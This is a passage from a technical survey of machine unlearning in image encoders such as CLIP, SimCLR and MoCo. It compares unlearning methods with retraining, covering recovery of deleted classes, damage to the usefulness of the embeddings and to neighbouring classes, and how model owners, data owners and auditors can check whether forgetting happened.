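Retraining does not make deleted classes hard to detect either. With 20 classes deleted from CIFAR-100, a detector for separating their images from the rest had an AUC of 89.8% on a retrained network, about the same as after ERASE. ERASE-M brought the detector down to chance, so it protects the deleted classes better but is further from retraining by this measure.

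### Records, people and prohibited categories

Neither standard is right for every request.

| Request | What a new classifier should recover | Does retraining satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove particular photographs from a category that stays | About as much of the category as before | Yes |
| Remove the influence of all images of a person or category | As much as from encoders retrained without them | Yes |
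| Prevent recognition of a person or category | No more than by guessing | Often not |
| Remove the influence and prevent recognition | No more than by guessing, from an encoder free of the influence | Only with a further change to the embeddings |

A privacy request about records belongs in the first two rows. If someone asks a company to delete their holiday pictures, and one shows a truck, the encoder should still recognise trucks, so testing whether a new classifier can recover trucks would reveal almost nothing about those pictures. Even if the company must delete every photograph of the person, retraining without those photographs removes their influence, and a new classifier may still recognise the person from fresh photographs.

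A ban on recognition belongs in the third row, whether it concerns a person who objects to being identified or, in another of Cai and colleagues' examples, a category that a service's own policy prohibits. Under such a ban, high recovery is a failure even if a retrained encoder would give the same figure.

An instruction to "forget this person" could mean any of the last three requests, so the company has to find out which one is meant before choosing a test.

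### What the contrastive experiments leave out

Kim, Gao, Yong, Habbati and their respective colleagues all experimented on networks trained with class labels. Cai and colleagues kept CLIP frozen, so their CLIP results show what can be recovered from an existing contrastive encoder, but not what could be recovered from one that had never trained on the class. The dog experiments on CLIP and MERU have the same limitation.

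Wang and colleagues retrained MoCo and SimCLR after removing randomly chosen photographs from every category. Their results therefore don't show how well a new classifier would recognise a category that was entirely missing from the encoder's training data.

None of these studies measures the retrained level for a whole class in SimCLR, MoCo or CLIP. The theory suggests it would be high, but what a probe can prove depends greatly on whether it is 60% or 95%. The experiment would take fairly little compute on CIFAR-10. One class is a tenth of the images, and retraining SimCLR without a tenth of them took Wang and colleagues 152 minutes, so ten retrained encoders would take about 25 hours. Repeating this for CLIP at full scale would take far more compute.

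It is also unclear whether contrastive encoders have a shortcut like the one Gao and colleagues found. In SimCLR and MoCo, an unlearning update might lower its loss by changing mostly the projection head rather than the released embeddings. Researchers could test this by comparing probes of the embeddings after an update to the whole network with probes after an update to the projection head alone.

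## What forgetting does to the usefulness of the embeddings

Developers usually check that an unlearned encoder is still useful by measuring its accuracy on the retained classes. This is a weak test, because people also use encoders for tasks the developers don't know about.

A comparison in *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* shows that testing only on the dataset used for unlearning can miss severe damage to the model. To remove airplanes from CLIP, the team fine-tuned it on the other nine classes of CIFAR-10. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 81.3% to zero on airplanes and rose from 70.4% to 92.6% on the other nine classes. But accuracy also fell from 59.8% to 0.3% on ImageNet and from 60.9% to 1.1% on photographs of food. Part of this collapse may come from the set-up, since it is surprising after at most two passes at a very low learning rate.

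Retained accuracy does not reflect this damage, partly because many unlearning methods continue to train on the retained images. Separating a known set of classes also requires only some of an encoder's features, so an encoder that loses the details of petals can still separate roses from trucks, but it will be worse at identifying flower species.

### Equal outputs from different features

In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) proved that two models can give the same outputs and still differ once someone trains their heads further. Suppose a retrained model and an unlearned model give the same scores to N images. A user freezes both encoders and updates each head with one gradient step on image i. This changes the score of any other image j in proportion to the dot product of the two images' embeddings. If that dot product differs between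 the encoders, the models' scores for j no longer match.

Adding up the disagreements after separate updates on each of the N images gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\lVert F^{+}_{\text{retr},i} - F^{+}_{\text{unl},i}\rVert^2}{\eta^2 \lVert g_i\rVert^2} = \big\lVert \Phi_{\text{retr}}\Phi_{\text{retr}}^{\top} - \Phi_{\text{unl}}\Phi_{\text{unl}}^{\top}\big\rVert^2$$

F⁺ holds a model's scores for all N images after the update on image i, η is the step size, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores of image i. The rows of Φ are the embeddings, and the Gram matrix ΦΦᵀ contains their dot products, which CKA compares after centring.

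For example, suppose encoder A places a rose at (1, 0) and a daisy at (0, 1), and its head has weights (1, 1). Encoder B places both flowers at (1, 0), and its head has weights (1, 0). Both models give each flower a score of 1. A user then lowers the rose's score with a gradient of 1 and a step size of 0.1, which changes the weights to (0.9, 1) and (0.9, 0). The rose now scores 0.9 in both models. The daisy still scores 1 with encoder A but drops to 0.9 with encoder B, because B gives both flowers the same embedding. An update on the daisy creates the same 0.1 difference in the rose's score. Each update contributes 0.1²/0.1² = 1 to the sum, so the total is 2, which matches the two entries where the Gram matrices differ by 1.

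The result holds however the encoders were trained, including contrastively. But it describes only one step, and some of the disagreement it counts is harmless. For example, doubling every embedding and halving the head's weights quadruples the Gram matrix but leaves the scores unchanged, and a fully trained new head could do equally well with either encoder.

### When deletion requires a new feature

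Dolgova and colleagues constructed a case in which the unlearned model would have to learn something new rather than lose something.

Each record in the example has a label of +1 or −1 and two kinds of evidence for it. One is a shortcut, a single number whose sign always matches the label. The other is an XOR pattern, which depends on whether two other numbers have the same sign, so neither number predicts the label alone. Equal signs mean +1 in the retained records and −1 in the forgotten ones.

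If the forget set is 1% of the data, the construction makes the pattern 99 times as strong in the forgotten records (0.99) as in the retained ones (0.01). The two groups then push the network in opposite directions with equal force, because 1% × 0.99 equals 99% × 0.01. A network trained on all the data therefore never learns the pattern and relies entirely on the shortcut.

Once the 1% is gone, nothing opposes the pattern in the retained records. In the small network that Dolgova and colleagues analysed, the pattern's weights grow in proportion to their current size, while the shortcut's weight does not. With enough retraining, the shortcut's weight becomes negligible compared with the pattern's.

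Approximate unlearning doesn't easily reproduce the balance between the shortcut and the pattern that retraining gives. Training on random labels for the forgotten records pushes the network's scores for them toward zero, but the network can reach zero by keeping the shortcut and using the pattern to cancel it. For a forget set that is a fraction ε of the data, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to the pattern's approaches (1 − ε)/(2ε), which is 49.5 in this example. Fine-tuning on the retain set at the same time leads to the same ratio. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the retrained balance, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

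The exact cancellation is contrived, and most small deletions probably change far less. Dolgova and colleagues don't assume that every deletion changes a network's features. Their proof also uses a loss with labels. Contrastive encoders can rely on shortcuts too, such as matching colours, which SimCLR's distortions are meant to prevent, but the theorem doesn't show that deleting data would change which shortcuts they learn.

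### Eight methods tested on flowers and pets

To see what happens in real networks, Dolgova and colleagues measured how many of a retrained network's features were missing after unlearning. They found the main directions in which each network's embeddings vary. Each direction gives every image a score, and they grouped similar patterns of scores from 20 retrained networks into features. The amount missing is

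$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t w_t^2\, d_t^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}}, \qquad d_t = \sqrt{1 - \min(1,\, \rho_t/\gamma)^2}$$

Here w_t is the strength of feature t in the retrained networks, ρ_t is its correlation with the closest match in the unlearned networks, and γ is the correlation that counts as a full match. Suppose γ is 0.8 and there are two features, with strengths 3 and 1. If the stronger feature has a full match and the weaker one's best correlation is 0.4, then D is 0.27. If the two correlations are swapped, D is 0.82.

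The experiment used ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with about 21,000 categories. The team fine-tuned it with labels on CIFAR-100, then deleted one class from each of that dataset's 20 groups of five, which removed 20% of the data. After unlearning, they froze each encoder and trained new heads, some on the retained classes and others on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs in 102 categories.

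The table gives accuracies as percentages. The highest possible accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 80%, because the test images include the deleted classes, which a head for the retained classes can't predict.

| Encoder | Retained training images | CIFAR-100 test images | Missing features, D | Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.049 | 89.71 |
| Retrained | 100.0 | 70.8 | 0.000 | 90.29 |
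| Influence unlearning | 100.0 | 70.3 | 0.050 | 89.69 |
| Representation unlearning | 100.0 | 70.4 | 0.079 | 85.61 |
| Local teacher distillation | 100.0 | 68.1 | 0.099 | 85.49 |
| SalUn | 99.6 | 67.4 | 0.134 | 80.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.7 | 66.7 | 0.139 | 79.62 |
| NegGrad+ | 99.8 | 68.8 | 0.144 | 84.44 |
| AMUN | 99.6 | 66.7 | 0.151 | 78.00 |
| Random labels | 99.0 | 66.6 | 0.160 | 75.46 |

Accuracy varies by only one point on the retained training images but by almost fifteen on flowers. Accuracy on the test images is more informative but can still be misleading. Influence unlearning and representation unlearning have nearly equal test accuracy, but representation unlearning is four points less accurate on flowers.

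Influence unlearning did best on flowers because it barely changed the encoder, which lacks about as many of the retrained network's features as the original encoder does. Its head still recognised 100% of the forgotten training images, so it hadn't forgotten the classes even at the output. A developer who judged these methods only by how useful the embeddings remained would choose influence unlearning, even though it did almost nothing.

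Fine-tuning lowered the score on flowers by more than ten points, although its training objective has no forgetting term. NegGrad+, which also raises the loss on the forgotten images, lowered it by only six points. Much of the damage may therefore come from further training on a small dataset, regardless of which data is being removed. D is also an imperfect guide to how well the embeddings transfer, since NegGrad+ is missing slightly more features than SalUn but transfers better.

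Retraining didn't reduce performance on flowers, and the pretraining probably helped. Retraining repeated only the fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, so the encoder kept what it had learned from ImageNet-21k. The unlearning methods may have damaged features from that pretraining that they weren't meant to remove.

On Oxford-IIIT Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, encoders with more missing features also lost more accuracy. Results with a ResNet-56 were broadly similar, including in a test of whether unlearning would remove a colour shortcut. That test deleted only 4.64% of the images, which showed sea animals against blue backgrounds and plants against green ones.

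A method could also match retraining on standard measures but behave differently after further training. Representation unlearning came closest to retraining in average accuracy on retained, forgotten and test images. But after Dolgova and colleagues trained new heads on the retained images and half of the forgotten ones, its results on the forget set were among the furthest from those of retraining.

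### Putting the missing features back

A generally damaged encoder could cause both the missing features and the poor transfer. To test whether the missing features cause the poor transfer, Dolgova and colleagues added them back. They paired each unlearned network with a retrained one from the same random seed and appended the retrained network's scores for the missing features to the unlearned embeddings. They added the features in four stages and trained a new head at each stage.

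For SalUn, this recovered most of the lost accuracy on both flowers and pets, while adding the same number of random features did not. The results for AMUN, NegGrad+ and local teacher distillation also moved closer to those of retraining. Restoring missing features and removing ones that retraining wouldn't have produced also made the encoders behave more like retrained ones after they partially relearned the forget set.

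The comparison with random features is not fully convincing, because each random feature was a projection of the unlearned network's own embedding and so gave a linear head no new information. The restored features came from a different and better network. A stronger control would add retrained features that the unlearned network already matched well. The experiment still shows that the unlearned embeddings lacked information useful for the new tasks. It doesn't offer a repair, because an owner who has the retrained network can release that network instead.

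### The cost of deletion and the cost of the method

The difference in usefulness between the original encoder's embeddings and those of an encoder retrained without the deleted data is the loss from deletion itself, which even perfect unlearning would cause. Any further loss in the unlearned encoder comes from the unlearning method.

Kim and colleagues report figures for their ResNet-50 trained with labels, after deleting 100 random ImageNet classes. They tested the embeddings without training a new head, by giving each test image the most common label among its five nearest neighbours in a labelled set. The datasets were Office-Home (everyday objects), CUB (200 bird species) and DomainNet-126 (photographs, paintings and drawings). All figures are percentages, and the first column gives the existing head's accuracy on test images of the retained classes.

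| Network | Retained ImageNet classes | Office-Home | CUB birds | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.5 | 80.3 | 43.4 | 84.0 |
| Retrained | 75.6 | 77.3 | 36.9 | 82.0 |
| Pseudo-labels | 76.9 | 80.3 | 43.3 | 84.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.0 | 78.4 | 39.0 | 81.6 |
| SCRUB | 65.7 | 74.7 | 42.2 | 80.9 |
| SalUn | 19.1 | 38.5 | 8.0 | 42.5 |
| Random labels | 13.0 | 44.0 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 11.3 | 29.7 | 10.4 | 42.2 |

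Deleting the data lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on birds and by two to three on the other datasets. Gradient ascent lowered it by another 26.5 points on birds, a loss due entirely to the method. Accuracy on the retained classes can also exaggerate the damage to the embeddings. On those classes, SCRUB scored ten points lower than retraining, but on birds it scored five points higher, so its classifier head was damaged more than its embeddings.

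The pseudo-label method labels each image to be forgotten with the retained class that the original network scores highest. Its accuracy on all three new datasets was almost identical to the original network's. This is good for users, but it suggests that the embeddings may still reflect the 100 forgotten classes, since a network that had never seen them would have been worse at birds. Kim and colleagues' harder test deletes the classes most similar to those in Office-Home. In a retrieval example from that test, the images nearest to a query also resembled the original network's results more than the retrained network's.

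There is less evidence for encoders trained without labels. Wang and colleagues trained SimCLR and MoCo encoders on CIFAR-10 and ran linear probes on the same dataset. The table shows the probes' accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. Gradient ascent barely changed the encoders when it was used to remove a tenth of the data, so its results stand in for those of the original encoders.

| Encoder | Data removed | Gradient ascent | Retrained | Alignment Calibration | Fine-tuning |
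|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 10% | 88.3 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| SimCLR | 10% | 89.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 87.3 |
| SimCLR | 50% | 88.6 | 85.2 | 83.9 | 85.5 |

Deletion and Alignment Calibration each reduced performance by less than a point when a tenth of the data was removed. When half was removed, deletion reduced it by at least three points and Alignment Calibration by a little over one. Wang and Chen's gradient penalty caused a larger drop, of three to ten points. None of these tests involves a new category, so they could miss the kind of loss that Dolgova and colleagues found on flowers. A test that trains a head on flowers or pets before and after unlearning would be easy to add.

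How much deletion harms the embeddings also depends on which images are removed. The memorisation experiments with masked autoencoders showed that removing unusual images can hurt performance on later tasks more than removing the same number at random.

### Damage to similar classes

Averages over many classes can also hide severe damage to a few. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), Dolgova and Stich show that the classes closest to the forgotten data are most at risk.

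When gradient ascent is used to forget one record in linear regression, the extra error on a retained record, compared with retraining, is to a first approximation proportional to the square of the dot product between the two records' feature vectors. If the vectors have length one, a retained record with a similarity of 0.8 to the forgotten one has 16 times as much extra error as a record with a similarity of 0.2.

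They then deleted half of the "couch" images from a ResNet-56 trained with labels on CIFAR-100. The other half stayed, so the network should still recognise couches. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Network | All test images | Retained couch images | Couch test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 72.1 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 71.5 | 74.6 | 32.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
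| Random labels | 67.9 | 88.2 | 50.2 |
| Local teacher distillation | 70.8 | 97.4 | 43.0 |

Influence unlearning scores only 0.6 points below retraining on the full test set, but nearly 18 points below it on couches. Couches are one class in a hundred, so they hardly affect the average.

Dolgova and Stich propose their own remedy, local teacher distillation. They argue that random labels do harm because a retrained network wouldn't give random answers on the forgotten images. They therefore train a small network, the teacher, on the retained images closest to the forget set, and use its predictions as the new labels. The teacher classified 47.9% of the forgotten couch images correctly, close to the retrained network's 47.4%. A teacher trained on randomly chosen retained images got almost none right.

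The remedy protects the neighbours much better than gradient ascent does, but it needs labels for the retained images. It also lowered the Flowers-102 score by almost five points in the later experiment, so good predictions near the forget set don't guarantee that the encoder keeps its other features.

Unlearning can damage CLIP in the same way. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* tested removing marmosets while keeping three other kinds of monkey. These are the zero-shot accuracies, in percent, for CLIP with a ResNet-50.

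| Model | Marmosets | Other monkeys | All of ImageNet | Food | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0 | 54.7 | 59.8 | 60.9 | 92.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.9 | 32.2 | 22.9 | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuning on other monkeys | 2.5 | 87.1 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 43.1 |
| The paper's method | 0.0 | 50.2 | 54.5 | 62.9 | 81.5 |

After gradient ascent, the encoder recognized almost none of the other monkeys but kept about half its accuracy on ImageNet as a whole. This was an especially hard test for the other monkeys because the unlearning also used the caption "monkey" for the marmosets. Fine-tuning instead improved recognition of the monkeys but reduced accuracy on everything else.

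The paper's method limits both kinds of damage. It selects the layers that matter much more for marmosets than for other monkeys and trains them to separate marmoset pictures from the caption. It then trains on the other monkeys and averages the new weights with the original ones. The proportions are those that give the best zero-shot accuracy on a small calibration set. In image searches afterwards, neither "monkey" nor "marmoset" returned marmosets, and "panda" still returned pandas. These searches and accuracies depend on text, so they don't show how well a new head would distinguish the monkeys.

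An encoder can forget one class without losing much accuracy on similar classes. When Pujol Vidal and colleagues used Alignment Calibration to remove dogs from CLIP, most of the misclassified dogs were labelled as cats, but accuracy on actual cats hardly changed. Unlike gradient ascent, Alignment Calibration trains on retained pairs during the update, and these probably included many cats.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same link between similarity and damage in language models. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports it in image generators, where removing a concept does more harm the more entangled it is with other concepts.

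How researchers average their results therefore matters a lot. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) measures CLIP's total loss of knowledge as the fall in accuracy on datasets not used during unlearning. It gives less weight to datasets similar to the forgotten one, on the grounds that forgetting a set of videos that includes "biking" will naturally affect "motorbike" in another dataset. This weighting is sensible for measuring general damage, but it discounts the classes most likely to lose accuracy, so a developer who wants to protect those classes has to report their accuracy separately.

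### When forgetting and usefulness conflict

Removing the influence of some images has to make the encoder less useful only if it learned something from them that it can't learn from the rest. Removing a random tenth of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by about half a point, while removing 100 ImageNet classes lowered accuracy on birds by 6.5 points. An owner who promises to remove those classes' influence therefore can't also promise to keep the original accuracy on birds. If an unlearning method lowers accuracy more than retraining does, the extra loss is avoidable in principle, and a better method could reduce it without forgetting any less.

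Requiring that an encoder no longer recognise a class conflicts more directly with keeping its embeddings useful. Gao and colleagues note that features which transfer well to new tasks also make it hard to remove information about a class, since even a retrained encoder has them. In the earlier example, the encoder had one number for wheels and one for wings. Deleting the number for wings hides airplanes fairly well, because it leaves them at 0.8, close to cars at 1. But it also leaves both birds and ships at 0, so the embeddings no longer distinguish them.

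An owner can avoid some of this by moving only the airplane embeddings. ERASE does this and kept most of its accuracy on new tasks, but the owner must keep a system that recognises airplanes. Even then, a customer who wants to distinguish airliners from gliders needs the information that the ban is meant to remove, so no unlearning method can both serve that customer and enforce the ban.

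## Who can check that an encoder has forgotten

When a company says its encoder has forgotten some data, other people may be unable to test the claim. Three parties might want to test it: the model owner, which trained the encoder; a data owner, who asked the model owner to remove some images; and an outside auditor.

| Party | What they have | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The training data and the weights before and after unlearning | Enough compute for many retrained encoders |
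| Data owner | Their own images, with embeddings from before and after | The weights, the other training data and a retrained encoder |
| Outside auditor | The released weights | The original weights, the training data and a retrained encoder |

### The model owner's comparison

Normally, only the model owner can compare the encoder with retrained ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend training several reference networks on the retain set with different random seeds, then running the same probe on every layer of each network. Their measure, ProbeGap, is the difference at each layer between the unlearned network's score and the references' average. A score far outside the references' range, in either direction, means the unlearned network doesn't resemble a retrained one.

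The probe has to cover every layer because a network can pass any test of its outputs and still retain the data in its internal layers. This happens when a developer only deletes a class score. The comparison works better for class deletion than for record deletion, because a probe scores almost the same on forgotten individual images as on new ones. For individual records, the model owner also needs membership inference.

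### What a data owner can conclude from a few images

Wang and colleagues designed Alignment Calibration partly for data owners. They assume that a data owner has too few images to train a shadow encoder and no retrained encoder to compare with, and so can use only the forgetting score, the drop in similarity between two views of the same image. The assumption is a little strong, since Liu, Qu and colleagues' attack succeeded with shadow encoders trained on a different dataset. But a data owner would still need thousands of other images and the compute to train on them.

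Wang and colleagues tested whether the forgetting score is reliable by retraining a MoCo encoder without 4,500 CIFAR-10 images, so that forgetting had certainly happened. They then calculated the score for each removed image. The average was 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.081.

If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, about 38% of the removed images have a negative score, which means their views became more similar. Someone with eight images would get a negative average about 19% of the time. That person could conclude that the company had done nothing, when it had retrained the encoder from scratch. Reducing this risk to 5% would take about 30 images.

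A positive average can also be misleading, because two encoders trained on the same data with different seeds give different similarities. A small group of images could therefore have a positive average even if the company retrained without removing them. To interpret the score, the data owner would need to know how much it varies between training runs that keep the images.

### Alignment matrices

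Wang and colleagues therefore also look at the similarities between different forgotten images. The data owner makes two views of each image and compares every first view with every second view. This gives an alignment matrix, with the similarities between views of the same image on the diagonal and those between different images everywhere else. The alignment gap matrix is the matrix before unlearning minus the matrix after. Its diagonal holds each image's forgetting score, and a negative number elsewhere means two different images have become more similar.

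Wang and colleagues show these matrices for eight forgotten CIFAR-10 images and a MoCo encoder. The table gives the entries for the first image. Some gaps differ by 0.01 from the difference between the rounded similarities.

| First image compared with | Similarity before | Similarity after Alignment Calibration | Gap, Alignment Calibration | Gap, retraining | Gap, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
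| Itself | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2nd image | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| 3rd image | 0.34 | 0.42 | −0.07 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 4th image | 0.31 | 0.37 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 5th image | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 6th image | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 7th image | 0.19 | 0.23 | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8th image | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

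This data owner can learn almost nothing from the forgetting score of 0.01, but the first image has moved closer to all seven others. Of the 28 pairs of different images, 27 became more similar, by 0.02 to 0.09. Negative calibration, the α term in the loss, is meant to have this effect. Eight images give 28 pairs but only eight forgetting scores, so a consistent shift is easier to see in the pairs.

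However, fine-tuning produced a similar pattern in this example, although its loss has no term for the forgotten images. Both methods continue training on the retained images, which may cause part of the shift after Alignment Calibration. Alignment Calibration had the larger average effect over all 4,500 images, but a data owner sees only a few of them. The two methods are easier to tell apart in CLIP, where Alignment Calibration made images much more similar to the wrong captions, while fine-tuning moved those similarities slightly in both directions.

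### A visible change is not proof of forgetting

Retraining moved some of the eight images slightly closer together and others slightly apart. A data owner who looks for a consistent shift would therefore reject a properly retrained encoder and accept one that the company had altered to produce that shift. The matrix is evidence that the encoder changed, but not that the images no longer influence it.

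Wang and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. Their closest reply is the ablation, in which negative calibration also brought the encoder closer to a retrained one. The benefit was larger when half of CIFAR-10 was removed from MoCo. There, adding negative calibration to positive calibration reduced the average gap from 4.12 to 2.00 points. So the visible change need not make the unlearning worse. But the average gap doesn't measure the similarities between different images, and it is in these similarities that the encoder differs from a retrained one.

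The ablation also supports the objection. With a tenth of the images removed, negative calibration alone did worse than plain fine-tuning. A company could therefore use only negative calibration, which is designed to have a visible effect, and omit the part of the loss that produces most of the forgetting.

A company that serves only embeddings could even fake the result without changing the encoder. Suppose it adds the same small vector to the embedding of every image on the deletion list, plus a little random noise for each view. Suppose also that the embeddings have length one, the shared vector has length 0.28, the noise has length 0.17, and all the additions are at right angles to the embeddings and to each other. A similarity of 0.20 between two of these images then rises to 0.25, and the similarity between two views of one image falls from 0.87 to 0.86. These are almost exactly the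 changes in the table.

### How an average hides exposed individuals

Model owners often report that a membership inference attack on the forgotten images is about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. But an attacker who can identify 20 of 1,000 forgotten images with certainty and guesses the rest would average only 51%.

The attack may also be too weak, because most attacks apply one rule to every image. Suppose the views of an unusual photograph have a similarity of 0.70 in encoders that never trained on it and 0.75 in encoders that unlearned it. For a plain photograph, the figures are 0.95 and 0.97. A single threshold of 0.85 classifies the plain photograph as training data and the unusual one as unseen in both kinds of encoder. An attacker with a separate threshold for each photograph could distinguish the two kinds.

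Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built such an attack, called U-LiRA. For each image, the attacker trains many shadow models with the image and makes them unlearn it, then trains many others without it. The attacker records each model's confidence in the correct label and fits one normal distribution to each group. If o is the confidence of the model under attack, the probability that it unlearned the image is

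$$p = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)}$$

where μ₁ and σ₁ describe the models that unlearned the image, and μ₀ and σ₀ describe those that never had it. After perfect unlearning the two distributions are the same, and p is always one half.

The team trained 256 supervised ResNet-18 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. They had each classifier separately unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images, which gave 10,240 unlearned models for each method. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and an ordinary attack that applies one rule to all images were both more than 78% accurate. After SCRUB or ℓ1-sparsity, the ordinary attack's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times the ordinary attack's. For example, if the ordinary attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%.

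Unlearning made some of the forgotten images easier to identify. It also affected people who had not requested it, since the attack worked better on nearly 70% of the retained images after NegGrad+. Hayes and colleagues suggest that continued training on the retain set increases overfitting to those images.

They attribute much of the problem to timing. Some images take more unlearning to forget than others, but the developer stops at the same point for all of them. An image that has been unlearned too far stands out because the model does unusually badly on it. Alignment Calibration could have the same problem, since the developer chooses one β for the whole forget set.

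### How much the stronger test changes

*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) also compared the two kinds of test. The ordinary attack understated the exposure of individual examples in 48 of 54 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and 53 of 54 on CIFAR-100. For record deletion on CIFAR-10, U-LiRA could not distinguish any method's result from the original model. In one case of class deletion, however, the ordinary attack overstated exposure, with an AUC of 68.6% when U-LiRA was at chance.

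Other results are more favourable to unlearning. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) reports an AUC close to 50% for its method under LiRA, the attack U-LiRA is based on. LiRA's shadow models train with or without an image but don't unlearn it, so this test is probably less demanding than U-LiRA.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) argues that LiRA's success has been overstated. The attack is much weaker against models whose developers have prevented overfitting, and Hayes and colleagues trained theirs without the random image alterations that help prevent it. A larger share of the images LiRA flags are also false alarms when few of the candidates are members. If LiRA finds 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, 91% of the flagged images are members when half the candidates are, but only 9% are when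 one candidate in a hundred is. The few images that LiRA flags most confidently also change between runs, so the paper recommends using it to rank images by risk.

A model owner could use U-LiRA to find the forgotten images that need more attention. Hayes and colleagues also found that the ordinary attack ranked the unlearning methods in much the same order as U-LiRA, so the ordinary attack is still useful for choosing between methods.

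### Per-example tests for contrastive encoders

U-LiRA needs a confidence in the correct label, which a contrastive encoder doesn't produce. Most attacks on contrastive encoders use one rule for all images. For example, Wang and colleagues' view-based attack applies a single threshold to the average similarity between views. Sun and colleagues proposed an attack based on the length of an embedding, but it compares training images as a group with other images as a group.

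Averages may hide exposed individuals here too. In one test by Sun and colleagues, a classifier trained on embeddings from a MoCo-v3 vision transformer identified 38% of the training images. The paper reports a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but attacks that did no better than chance identified about 10% of the training images, so the true rate was probably 10%.

The memorisation score of Wang, Kaleem and colleagues works on one image at a time. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) calls it the only existing way to measure memorisation in such encoders without labels. The score compares encoders trained with an image to encoders trained without it, so adapting it to unlearning would be fairly simple. The model owner could replace the label confidence in U-LiRA with the average similarity between an image's views. Suppose this similarity averages 0.80 in shadow encoders that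 unlearned the image and 0.76 in those that were never trained on it, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in both groups. If the released encoder gives 0.80, the probability that it unlearned the image is 88%.

None of these studies tried this on an unlearned contrastive encoder. On CIFAR-10 it would be slow but possible. Training MoCo on half the images took Wang and colleagues 67 minutes, and unlearning with Alignment Calibration took just under two minutes. At that speed, repeating Hayes and colleagues' design, with its 256 training runs, would take about 25 days on the same hardware, mostly split about evenly between training and unlearning. For an encoder as large as CLIP, even a small fraction of those runs would be out of reach for most model owners.

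### Relearning a class without the original data

An outside auditor usually has no training images and no earlier version of the model. *Source-Free Class Relearning*, by Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, describes a four-step audit for this situation. The auditor needs the released classifier's weights and has to know which class the owner deleted.

1. The auditor draws random vectors with the same number of dimensions as the embeddings and lets the head classify them.
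2. For each retained class, the auditor keeps the vectors that the head assigns to it most confidently, as examples of that class.
3. The auditor also takes the vectors that the head assigns to it least confidently and relabels them as the deleted class.
4. The auditor trains the head on these vectors, with the encoder frozen, and tests it on real images.

The uncertain vectors lie near the boundaries between classes, where a deleted class may have left a gap. They don't have to resemble real embeddings of that class. Training moves the head's weight vector for the deleted class towards the average of the uncertain vectors, which raises a real image's score if the image's embedding points in a broadly similar direction. For example, if the average is (0.5, 0.2) and a real embedding is (0.6, 0.1), their dot product is 0.32, so the score rises. If the real embedding is (−0.6, 0.1), the dot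 product is −0.28, so the score falls.

The relearning score is the harmonic mean of the gain in accuracy on the deleted class and 1 minus the drop in accuracy on the others. If accuracy on the deleted class rises from zero to 60% and accuracy on the rest falls by 3 points, the score is 2 × 0.97 × 0.60 / (0.97 + 0.60), or 0.74. The team then subtracts the score of a network retrained without that class.

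The table shows average accuracy on the deleted class, in percent, for a ResNet-18 trained with labels on CIFAR-10. The team deleted each of the ten classes in turn.

| Network | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 32.7 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 23.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 33.2 |
| SalUn | 8.4 | 80.9 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1 | 96.2 |

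DELETE and Bad Teacher suppressed the class almost completely at the output, yet the auditor recovered nearly all of it without using any training images. The auditor also recovered 32.7% of the class from the retrained network, which was never trained on it. Recovering a third of a class is therefore not evidence that its images still influence the encoder. Only much higher recovery suggests that, and the auditor needs a retrained network to know how much recovery to expect without the images' influence.

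Failure to recover a class proves even less, because the auditor has to guess which uncertain vectors belong to which deleted class, and a bad guess can make the audit fail. When the team deleted five CIFAR-100 classes together, the audit recovered none of them from DELETE, but when the team deleted ten, it recovered some.

The audit needs a classification head, and all of these experiments used encoders trained with labels. It therefore doesn't apply directly to SimCLR or MoCo, which are trained without labels and have no such head. In CLIP, the text embeddings of class names could serve as the head, though unlearning may have changed those too. An auditor with some labelled photographs of the class can instead train a linear probe, which works on any encoder but needs the same retrained reference.

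### What each party can establish

| Party | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Whether the encoder falls within the range of retrained ones on the tests it runs | That no other test would find a trace |
| Data owner | That the embeddings of their images have changed | Why they changed, or whether the images still have influence |
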